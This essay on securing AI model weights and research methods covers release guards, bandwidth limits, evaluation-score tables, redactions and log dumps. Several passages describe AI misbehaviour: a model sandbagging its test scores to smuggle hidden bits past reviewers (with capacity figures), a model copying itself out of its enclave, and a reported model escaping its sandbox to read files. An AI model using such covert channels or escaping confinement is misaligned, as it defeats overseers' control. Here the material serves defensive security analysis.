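A skilled analyst used to need many hours to piece scattered information together, which protected a lot of it. Simmons argues in a thesis that AI can now combine data from separate public-records releases to expose sensitive information, and recommends that agencies use AI to check for this risk before releasing anything. The Department of Defense's January 2025 manual already has officials ask whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence".

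Some of the clearest measurements come from identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) did this with language models, which picked out identifying details from ordinary posts, searched for people who matched, and compared the best candidates. One test linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. In the most successful test, the method found 68 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision, while the best method without language models found almost none. Among 1,000 people with a match to find, that would mean about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones.

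The figure may be too high for people who are trying to hide. The researchers needed to know the right answers for the Hacker News test, so they chose users whose profiles already pointed to their other accounts, and such users had little reason to be careful. The figure also doesn't show how often a model could discover a military operation. A forum user may write hundreds of posts about their own life, while the air base released only four items about Thursday. But the experiment shows that details too minor for anyone to remove can identify a person once a machine reads all of them.

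Agencies that run AI on their own secret networks face the same problem, because a model that reads thousands of unclassified files there may produce a classified compilation when answering a routine question. ISOO (2026) issued guidance in March on using classified information with AI. It confirms that the ordinary safeguarding rules apply and bars staff from entering classified information into systems not approved for it, but it gives no specific advice on compilations that an AI system creates.

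The same models could make mosaic claims easier to test. Before releasing the breakfast order, the air base could give a model on the Secret network everything already public about the base and ask it 100 times what will happen on Thursday. It could then add the order and ask another 100 times. If the model predicted secret departures in 2 runs without the order and in 30 runs with it, the base would have evidence for withholding the order, and a cleared judge could examine that evidence. If the order made no difference, the base would have a weaker case for withholding it, but the release might still be unsafe, since an adversary may have other pieces of information or a better model. The base would have to repeat the test as models improved, but it could not take back what it had already released.

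## What a weight enclave must keep in and let out

A developer of advanced AI has to keep its model's weights and its research methods inside the enclave, while letting out the test results, reports and answers that make the model worth having. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, as much space as about 170 billion words of text, but a research method that made the model better may fit in an email.

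### What a rival would want

Weights are the obvious target, and a thief would not need an exact copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND notes that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink a 1-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight to 250 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections, so a quarter of the weights, about 63 gigabytes, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at most a tenth of their apparent size, or 100 gigabytes for this model.

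Research methods are much smaller than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better methods cut the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance, halving it about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing. These methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one.

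A rival can also learn from the model's answers. In distillation, the rival collects many answers and trains a new model to imitate them. In extraction, the rival tries to calculate the weights from the answers. Researchers with the same access as ordinary customers have extracted one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. Among the experts RAND interviewed, opinions on extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

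### Two boundaries

The most detailed public design for protecting weights is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, by Thiergart and colleagues. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024. The adversary considered in the draft is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The developer keeps its most sensitive work on a company network with no connection to outside networks. This network may cover offices and data centers in several cities, joined by encrypted lines. The network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that uses them directly, whether to train the model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network cable may connect two enclaves directly.

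Outgoing data must therefore cross an inner boundary, from the enclave to the company network, and then an outer boundary, from the company network to the outside world.

| | Inner boundary | Outer boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Low side | The developer's own vetted staff and systems | Everyone else |
| Network link | A controlled interface for loading code and querying the model | None |
| Check on incoming data | Only tested and signed code may run | Isolation, automated screening, and human review of quarantined data |
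| Check on outgoing data | A hardware limit on volume, plus monitoring | No procedure for exports in version 0.1 |

A mistake at the inner boundary is easier to repair than one at the outer boundary, because the data is still on an isolated network.

The design by Thiergart and colleagues lacks an export procedure partly because it is meant for a developer whose models do most of its AI research, which makes them worth more inside the company than as a product. A developer that also wanted to sell answers from the same model would need another arrangement. RAND suggests a sealed hardware device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

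Isolation can also fail. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automated tests to see whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year.

### Signed code and a limit on volume

Inside an enclave, nobody can open an ordinary programming session. Every program must pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs there. Models may write and run their own research experiments, but only in confined environments on the company network. Two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting.

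The rule on code has to be strict because harmless-looking programs can leak weights. RAND gives the example of a program that reads out one weight at a time, so that anyone who can run it often enough can copy the whole model. A researcher who is allowed to choose any formula for scoring the model's performance, and to see the score, can also extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker could combine several approved operations into a leak that none of them would cause alone. They suggest having the hardware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that engineers have checked as a whole. They say it is an open question whether such measures are feasible.

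If all of this fails, the developer still has the hardware limit on outgoing data. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, since the thief can't send data faster than the connection allows. It depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the developer needs, and the standard calls for other controls where they aren't. Version 0.1 gives no figure for the limit.

RAND does suggest one. At SL4, the level below, it proposes that all connections together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Using the effective size of 100 gigabytes, the limit for the model above would be:

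0.05 × 100 GB = 5 GB per year ≈ 160 bytes per second

A thief who used the entire connection would need 20 years to copy the weights. (The limit has to cover all the enclaves that hold the same model. Otherwise, ten enclaves could each leak a different tenth, and the theft would take two years.)

For text, however, 160 bytes per second is enough to send about 2.3 million words a day. A developer would need about 25 reviewers to read it all, at 90,000 words each. A thief could send a 1,000-word description of a secret training method in less than 40 seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key in a fifth of a second. Under the standard, staff carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted discs or drives, so someone who stole a disc or drive holding the weights would need only the key to read them. The limit therefore protects the weights well but gives small secrets almost no protection, so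 another control has to check what the outgoing data contains.

### Who reads the outgoing data

Version 0.1 requires human review only of incoming data. Automated detectors screen imports for content that could corrupt a model, such as poisoned training data, and quarantine anything suspicious. People then review all of the quarantined data or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. The NIST control behind this screening also covers information that is "inappropriate for release from the source network", but Thiergart and colleagues apply it only to malicious content.

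For outgoing data, the SL5 standard adds monitoring to the hardware limit. The developer counts how much data leaves, looks for unusual traffic and checks for steganography. The standard doesn't require a person to read outgoing files or a guard to check them against a list of permitted formats. It was still at version 0.1 after its latest update, on June 4, 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). That update didn't change the outbound control.

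This omission isn't necessarily a decision against review. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and it expects developers to add most of the controls from existing high-security standards. A review office takes much less time to set up than a shielded data center. The NIST text it reproduces also describes preventing leaks as closely related to the work of guards. Still, under version 0.1 alone, a file that is small enough and looks normal to the monitors can leave an enclave without being read.

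RAND's recommendations give people a larger role:

| RAND level | Limit on outgoing data | Human review of outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | For researchers who run their own code on the weights, for example, under 1% of the weights' size per year | Staff monitor a sample |
| SL4 | A hardware limit on all network connections, for example 5% per year | Sampling continues, and any unfamiliar behavior raises an alert |
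| SL5, isolated network | 50 GB per month by any route, including discs and paper | Several people review and approve every release |

At SL5, RAND expects releases from the isolated network to be rare. Any disc or drive that leaves must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

Under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a thief could remove the example model's effective 100 gigabytes in two months if the reviewers approved everything. The reviewers therefore provide much of the protection for a model of this size, though the limit may have looked tighter for the larger models RAND expected.

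RAND's experts also disagreed about whether limiting the volume of outgoing data is worthwhile. Some called it extremely useful and said it would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both groups could be right about different developers. A laboratory that exports a few reports a week would barely notice a limit of 160 bytes per second, while one with millions of customers could not operate under it.

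More general advice tends to focus on access. The deployment chapter of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for model weights, all of which concern who may access the weights, where they are stored or how to encrypt them.

### What developers say they do

Much less public evidence exists about developers' own practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and describes information security as one of the ways developers have committed to reduce severe risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories promise "adequate cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure. That promise is too general for an outsider to tell whether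 anyone reads the outgoing data.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running a model inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that limits what even the machine's operators can access. This helps keep the weights secret while the model is running, but the model's answers still have to leave the environment, and the hardware doesn't check what they reveal.

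*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. If that is right, some of them may already have staff who sample outgoing data, as RAND recommends at that level. But the estimate covers their overall security, so it doesn't establish that any company does this. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Such access is much less than a copy of the weights, but it is enough for a rival to start collecting the model's answers for distillation.

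### What has to come out

Five kinds of data have to leave an enclave. The sizes below are illustrative and assume 6 bytes per word. The third column gives the time each would take to send at 160 bytes per second.

| Flow | Example and size | Time to send | Structure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | 500 test results, 10 KB | 1 minute | Fixed fields and numbers | Showing a rival or attacker what the model can do |
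| Written findings | A 10,000-word report, 60 KB | 6 minutes | Free prose | Describing a secret method |
| Logs and transcripts | A day's work by 1,000 AI agents, 6 GB | 14 months | Fixed fields mixed with prose and code | Exposing methods in material too long to read |
| Interpretability data | A model's internal values for a 1,000-word-piece text, 2 GB | 5 months | Large tables of numbers | Revealing the weights in data that nobody can read |
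| Answers to users | 100 million answers of 300 words, 180 GB | 36 years | Free text, code and images | Distillation, or data hidden in the wording |

The log figure assumes that each agent writes a million words a day. The interpretability figure assumes a model with 100 layers that computes 10,000 values per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), at 2 bytes per value. That is 2 megabytes per token, so the internal values for 500 such texts would take up as much space as the weights.

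These flows also go to different places. Scores and findings may have to cross both boundaries, since regulators and the public read them too. Interpretability data usually needs to reach only the developer's researchers, and most of it can stay in the enclave if their tools run there. Logs are mainly for staff on the company network, though an outside investigator may need some of them after an accident. Answers cross the inner boundary when employees or research agents use the model, and both boundaries when customers do.

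A developer can shrink most of these flows before they reach a boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results into totals, keeping only the necessary information, and removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A powerful model could also send out a short plan for an experiment and leave weaker models on the company network to write the code. They propose these steps to save bandwidth, but shorter outputs are also quicker to review. However, a rival could learn how to run an important experiment from the same few sentences that instruct the weaker model.

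### The argument for release guards

The case for putting guards and reviewers at an enclave's boundaries rests on six premises. If all of them hold for a flow, the developer can let that flow out while keeping the loss of secrets within a limit it has chosen. Whether they hold may depend on the flow and on whether it is crossing the inner or outer boundary.

1. People or software can recognize the secret. The air base had a classification guide that listed its secret facts. A developer would need a similar guide to its research methods, specific enough for a reviewer to spot one in a report. A complete file of weights is easy to recognize from its size and format, but a small encrypted piece of it looks like random data.

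2. The output fits a narrow format. A guard can enforce a rule that each score is a whole number from 0 to 100, and such a score has little room for anything else. It can't do the same for a page of analysis, because the writer needs the freedom to say something unexpected.

3. A competent reviewer can understand the output. The reviewer has to know the research well enough to see what a sentence or a table would tell a rival. For some data, such as a model's internal values, there may be no such person.

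4. The volume fits the reviewers' capacity. If it doesn't, the developer can hire more reviewers, produce less output or have people read only a sample, which will probably miss a single bad file.

5. Someone can track what the releases disclose together. For weights, this can be as simple as counting bytes. For research methods, it means remembering which hints have already left and noticing when the next one completes the picture. For answers, the developer would have to estimate how many a rival needs to train a good imitation, and whether different customers are working for the same rival.

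6. The sender is honest, or has only limited room to hide data. The sender may be an employee, a program or the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the enclave as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to it. If the developer can't trust the sender, it needs a ceiling on how many hidden bits each release can carry and on how many releases the sender can make.

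## Releasing evaluation results

A table of test scores comes closer to meeting those six premises than anything else that has to leave a weight enclave. It is small and numeric, and people who work on evaluations can read it. A release guard that can't handle score tables is unlikely to handle logs or answers to customers.

### A table of 500 scores

Suppose a developer puts a new model through 500 tests and wants to send the scores to its own staff, to a government tester and eventually to the public. The release could go as follows:

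1. Before testing starts, the developer registers the 500 tests with the guard in a fixed order. Each entry has a code for the test, the number of questions, and any threshold at which a score would call for closer scrutiny.
2. An approved evaluation program runs the tests inside the enclave and writes one row per test, with the test's code, the model version and the score.
3. The program labels the table as evaluation scores and signs the label together with the table's hash.
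4. The guard verifies the signature and checks the format, as it would for a truck report. It then rounds the scores, adds an error range to each, and rebuilds the table under its own label.
5. Two people approve the rebuilt table. One knows the tests, and the other works outside the team that built the model.
6. The guard records the table in its release ledger and sends it at a fixed hour.

The label depends on where the table came from. Origin is weaker evidence here than it was for the air base's weather station, because the evaluation program has to run the model and so works right beside the weights. The format therefore has to provide most of the protection.

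The guard can work out the error range without any help from the program. If a test has n right-or-wrong questions and the model gets a share p of them right, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 60.4 percent on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the usual 95 percent range is roughly 5 points either way. (If the test gives partial credit and weights its questions equally, the formula used here, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit on the standard error.) Letting the program fill in the error range would be a mistake, because a free field with 100 possible values for each score would let the table carry about 3,300 more bits, two-thirds as much as the scores themselves can carry.

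### How much the table can carry

If each score is one of 1,000 values (0.0 to 99.9 percent, with a perfect score entered as 99.9), the table can carry at most:

500 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 5,000 bits ≈ 620 bytes

Releasing a table of evaluation scores is about as safe for the weights as a release can be. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. A thief who controlled every digit of every score would need about 1.6 billion tables to get the model out uncompressed, which would take more than 4 million years at one table a day. RAND advises treating the weights as a tenth of their apparent size, but even then the thief would need 160 million tables.

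Small secrets are another matter, as the number of encryption keys that fit in one table shows:

| Scores rounded to | Possible values | Bits in 500 scores | Tables needed for 1 TB | 256-bit keys per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | 1,000 | 4,983 | 1.6 billion | 19 |
| 1 point | 101 | 3,329 | 2.4 billion | 13 |
| 5 points | 21 | 2,196 | 3.6 billion | 8 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 500 | 16 billion | 1 |

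Even a table of pass/fail results is large enough to encode the decryption key for a stolen drive. Ten tables at the finest rounding could encode a 1,000-word description of a training method.

Someone would have to hide the secret in the evaluation results, and engineers can inspect the evaluation program for code that does this, but they can't inspect the model in the same way. The model produces the answers, so it could control its scores by deliberately getting questions wrong, even if the program reports the scores accurately. By controlling only the last digit of each score, it could send about 1,660 bits without changing any score by a full point. If scores are rounded to whole points, the model has to change them by larger amounts to send information. Choosing the questions at random also makes it harder for the model to get an exact score.

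No model is known to have done this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

### Scores near a threshold

Rounding can also hide whether a score crossed a threshold, which the public ought to know. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a score of 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks. The company had set a threshold of 0.6, below which a score would rule out a certain level of research ability and above which it would require closer scrutiny. Rounded to two decimal places, 0.604 and 0.596 both become 0.60, so a reader couldn't tell which side of the threshold the score was on.

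The guard can fix this by comparing the unrounded score with the registered threshold and adding "above" or "below", which releases at most one more bit per score.

A developer could also use random variation in scores to hide that a model has crossed a threshold. If it ran the 400-question test ten times with fresh questions and exported only the lowest score, a model with a true score of 60.4 would typically be reported at about 56.6. The guard should therefore accept only the first run of each registered test, or require the results of all ten runs.

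Some scores mean little without an explanation. Anthropic also tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are sensible reasons, but the score table has no field for them, and adding one would bring back the problems of the "remarks" field. The explanation has to be released separately, as prose, after review by people who can judge it.

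Evaluation results contain little enough prose for a person to read it all. A 10,000-word report takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) puts the company's August 2026 report at 186 pages, which would take one reviewer about a day. Finding qualified reviewers is harder. One person may know the research well enough to see what a rival would learn, but someone else will probably have to judge what a weapon-maker would learn, so the two approvals should come from people with different expertise.

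### Short results that do harm

The calculation limits how much hidden data a release can carry. It doesn't measure the harm that a result can do in plain sight.

Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose safeguards failed to stop them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could publish the finding that the safeguards failed. Publishing even one page of those plans would be a different kind of release, though the page might be only 3 kilobytes.

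Releasing even one bit of an evaluation result can disclose sensitive information. If a nuclear weapons expert marks a model's answer to a technical question as correct and that mark is released, anyone who can put the question to the model learns that they can trust its answer, which may be all they lacked. A total score on 100 questions doesn't reveal this, provided that the developer never publishes a second total for 99 of them, because the difference between the two totals would reveal the mark on the remaining question.

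Test questions and answers need protection because once they are public, they end up in training data, and later scores on the test become less meaningful.

Details that identify a security weakness should not be released until the weakness is fixed. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 discloses that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the confined test environment) to read files outside it. That sentence informs readers and is of almost no use to an attacker. A sentence naming the flaw would be just as short but could help an attacker exploit it.

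A guard can enforce some of this by releasing only totals over many questions and replacing descriptive test names with codes. People who know the hazard must decide which tests need this treatment, and some of them work under their own secrecy rules.

### Nuclear knowledge in a form a company can use

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) revealed that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, was testing Anthropic's Claude models. The arrangement was awkward because only people who know the secrets can tell whether a model has given one away, and they can't explain their reasons to the company.

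According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They developed the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, which was downgrading in the broad sense of the word. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that now monitors a share of Claude's traffic.

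NNSA and Anthropic needed a second exchange to check the classifier. Neither could hand over real examples, because NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic took sample prompts from NNSA and generated more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

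A verdict of "harmful" or "benign" on each of 300 prompts adds up to only 300 bits, and NNSA's experts could read every prompt before they answered, so this was close to an ideal release. It still required some trust in the partner, because a hostile one could have submitted prompts that came gradually closer to a secret and noted where the verdict changed.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Those figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have had only about 80 harmless ones. With no errors in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent. The classifier did raise false alarms on real traffic, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss news about nuclear weapons. A further step, which summarized flagged conversations together,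 correctly identified these as harmless.

The project is an encouraging example of getting knowledge out of a secret setting. It did much less to inform the public about a model, since Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's scores but not what a year of red-teaming found about Claude.

### Government testing before release

Governments also test models for other dangers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to its systems at several stages of development. Before Opus 4.5 was released, both bodies tested it in areas including weapons, hacking and misalignment. Anthropic promised each of them a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report, so the two governments would get a more detailed version of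 the findings than the public.

In May 2026 the American center reached testing agreements with three more developers. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. The center had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder adds that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing.

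Classified testing makes sense if the testers need secret knowledge to write the questions. But the results then start out on a classified network, and anything that leaves it needs a release decision, even a harmless score. The agency that makes the decision may have its own reasons to refuse.

American practice since then has not been reassuring. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later, nobody had published it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and got 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents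 despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't examine the test rules or the scores.

### Outside reviewers who see the redacted text

Developers have gone further than the White House in one respect, by letting outsiders read the text they redact. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions and found that the redactions were justified on balance.

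METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, explains how it judged redactions. It considered:

- how much Anthropic had cut, and of what kind
- whether it agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of the cut text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic labeled four of the five redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR considered the first four labels appropriate, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have labeled the fifth "public safety and operational security". It thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. METR concluded that the public would not have learned much more about the risk if Anthropic had released the five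 passages.

This is good evidence that the redactions in that report did not hide bad news, but weaker evidence that no other bad news was left out, because the private material went well beyond the five redacted passages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report. In one answer, about a test of whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse on the test than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments. The sabotage report had no redaction to show readers that this information had been left out.

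METR encountered the same problem in another of the company's reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on, yet the company's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of secrecy, because a developer that leaves a result out will look more open than one that includes it and redacts a line.

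### When bad news is "sensitive"

A developer that controls the guard can withhold a bad score on the grounds that it is sensitive. This will often be true, because the results that would most embarrass a company, such as a finding that a safeguard fails or that a model helps with weapons, would also most help an attacker.

The U.S. executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A developer's redaction policy needs a similar rule, and someone other than the developer should enforce it.

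Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how hard it is to settle the question from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a good deal of bad news that Anthropic published, including the eleven-month lapse in the headline and a correction to its February assessment. But Anthropic redacted one incident in full. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft with access to internal documents, rated this incident among the most informative about alignment and wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published the objection and called the criticisms fair, but kept the redaction.

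A company trying to hide its failures would probably not have published that. But a favorable reading of the report still depends on assuming that Anthropic is not, as thezvi puts it, "silently omitting the worst of it".

The easiest remedy is to state a reason for each redaction. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. Reviewers can then check the reason given for each redaction, as METR did when it proposed a more accurate label for the public-safety redaction. Stating reasons doesn't help with results that were never included in the draft.

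An independent reviewer can look for those only with enough access and protection from dismissal. After a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks and let its employees share confidential information. That permission may be more useful than the transcripts, since employees know which results are missing.

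Reviewers who test models by invitation can lose access. Kelly (2026) describes reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company. In a trial in early 2026, METR let developers withdraw silently at any time until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the trial was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

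It also matters who decides that a review is necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's safety policy required one if a model was "highly capable" and the report "significantly redacted", but left the company to judge whether the redactions were significant. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This improves the written rules, but the trust had not used the power for the August report.

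Deadlines stop a developer from delaying bad news until nobody cares. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its August report included the lapse in its bioweapon filters that had ended in April. Automatic release at a deadline suits secrets that become less sensitive over time. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, and a training method loses value as rivals catch up. But a step in making a nuclear weapon will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, so for results of that kind, the deadline should trigger a reviewer's decision instead.

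The guard can help prevent unexplained omissions. Because the developer registered all 500 tests in advance, the guard can reject any table with a missing row and require "withheld" and a reason code in place of any missing score. Outsiders would then know how many results were withheld. They would also know what the tests covered, which is not always clear. The office of U.S. Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test were included in the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after the internet incidents.

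Withholding a score can also reveal information. If a developer withholds only alarming scores, readers can infer that any withheld score is alarming. The developer should decide before testing which tests' results it will never publish individually, and then withhold those results whether they are good or bad.

The reviewer's verdict could also have a fixed format. If the reviewer answers "yes", "partly" or "no" to each of METR's four criteria, there are 81 possible verdicts, or about 6 bits of information. A developer could not plausibly claim that 6 bits reveal a trade secret, so it would have no security reason to edit or withhold the verdict.

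## Releasing logs, transcripts and research data

A developer can decide what a table of scores will contain before the tests begin, but developers rarely plan logs so carefully. Programmers log whatever they think might help with some future problem, so a log can mix thousands of harmless lines about disk space with passwords, users' questions and details of how the developer trains its models. Engineers also want logs most urgently when something has just gone wrong, when it is hard to make careful release decisions.

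### What the records can expose

| Record | What it contains | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operational logs | Messages from machines and programs about settings, progress and errors | Passwords, keys, the layout of a training run |
| Agent transcripts | Instructions, answers, commands and code | User data, credentials an agent used, research methods |
| Error dumps | A copy of a program's memory when it failed | Weights, keys, users' text |
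| Training curves | The model's error and similar measures at each step | The training schedule, the effect of a new method |
| Interpretability data | The values a model computes internally as it reads | The text it was reading, hidden pieces of the weights |

Error dumps pose the greatest risk to the weights. vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide from an open-source project for running language models, explains that a dump from a graphics chip saves all of the chip's memory by default. For a large model, that can be hundreds of gigabytes, and much of it will be weights.

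Programmers sometimes leave passwords and keys in ordinary text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets. A scanner can often detect a key by its format, but it can't detect a research method this way because research methods have no fixed format.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort research methods, which they call algorithmic insights, into three categories, and different records reveal each of them:

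- Pretraining and training-time insights include model designs, ways to keep training stable and recipes for mixing data. The settings at the top of a log may list some of these. One training curve reveals little, but curves from models of several sizes could let a rival work out how performance improves with scale.
- Post-training insights improve a finished model cheaply, for example by training it on people's preferences. Transcripts from that stage would show what the developer rewards.
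- Inference and deployment insights make a model run faster or answer better. A performance log could reveal how the developer arranges the chips' memory or groups users' requests.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They point out that an overheard phone call could have leaked the idea behind the transformer, the design most language models use. A stolen insight can improve every model a rival trains afterwards, but only if the rival has enough chips, data and engineers to use it.

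### One gigabyte of text

At six bytes a word, a gigabyte of text holds about 167 million words. If each reviewer reads 90,000 words a day, a developer that exports a gigabyte a day needs:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 1,850 reviewers

Real logs are larger. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failed training runs on a large cloud platform and found an average of 16.92 gigabytes of logs per failure. One person would need about 31,000 working days, or more than 130 years, to read that much. The platform's engineers could diagnose a failure in 34.7 hours on average because they searched for only the relevant lines. A release reviewer has to check every line, since any of them might contain a secret.

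Reviewers who read only a sample can easily miss a secret. A team of 25 could read about 1.35 percent of a gigabyte in a day, so it would have a 98.65 percent chance of missing a password that appeared once. If an agent discussed a secret method in 100 places, the team would probably see one or two of those places.

### Diagnosing a failed training run

Suppose a training run inside the enclave stops because the model's error has become "not a number", the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. The engineers who maintain the training software work outside the enclave and need to know whether to replace a chip, correct the code or remove bad data.

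*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Meta of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 chips. A developer training at this scale therefore needs a release procedure that works several times a day.

Sending the raw dump would give the engineers the most evidence. At 160 bytes per second, a 300-gigabyte dump would take 59 years to send, so someone would have to carry it out on an encrypted drive. The encryption would protect the data in transit, but once the engineers decrypted it, a large part of the weights would be on a network that is supposed to hold none of them.

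A redacted core dump leaves out the contents of memory. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* documentation describes a setting that does this, but it is off by default. To save space, vLLM recommends five newer settings that each omit a different part of the dump, and notes that one of them was missing from the documentation. Redaction of this kind works as a blacklist, so anything not listed stays in the dump. A developer who relied on the same documentation to protect secrets could have left one kind of memory in the file.

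A hacking group based in China used a Microsoft signing key to break into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. In 2023 Microsoft believed that the group had obtained the key from a redacted crash dump. Microsoft wrote in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that a signing system on an isolated network crashed in April 2021, and a timing error left the key in a dump that should have omitted it. It said that staff then moved the dump to an internet-connected network for debugging, scanners there missed the key, and the hackers got in through an engineer's account.

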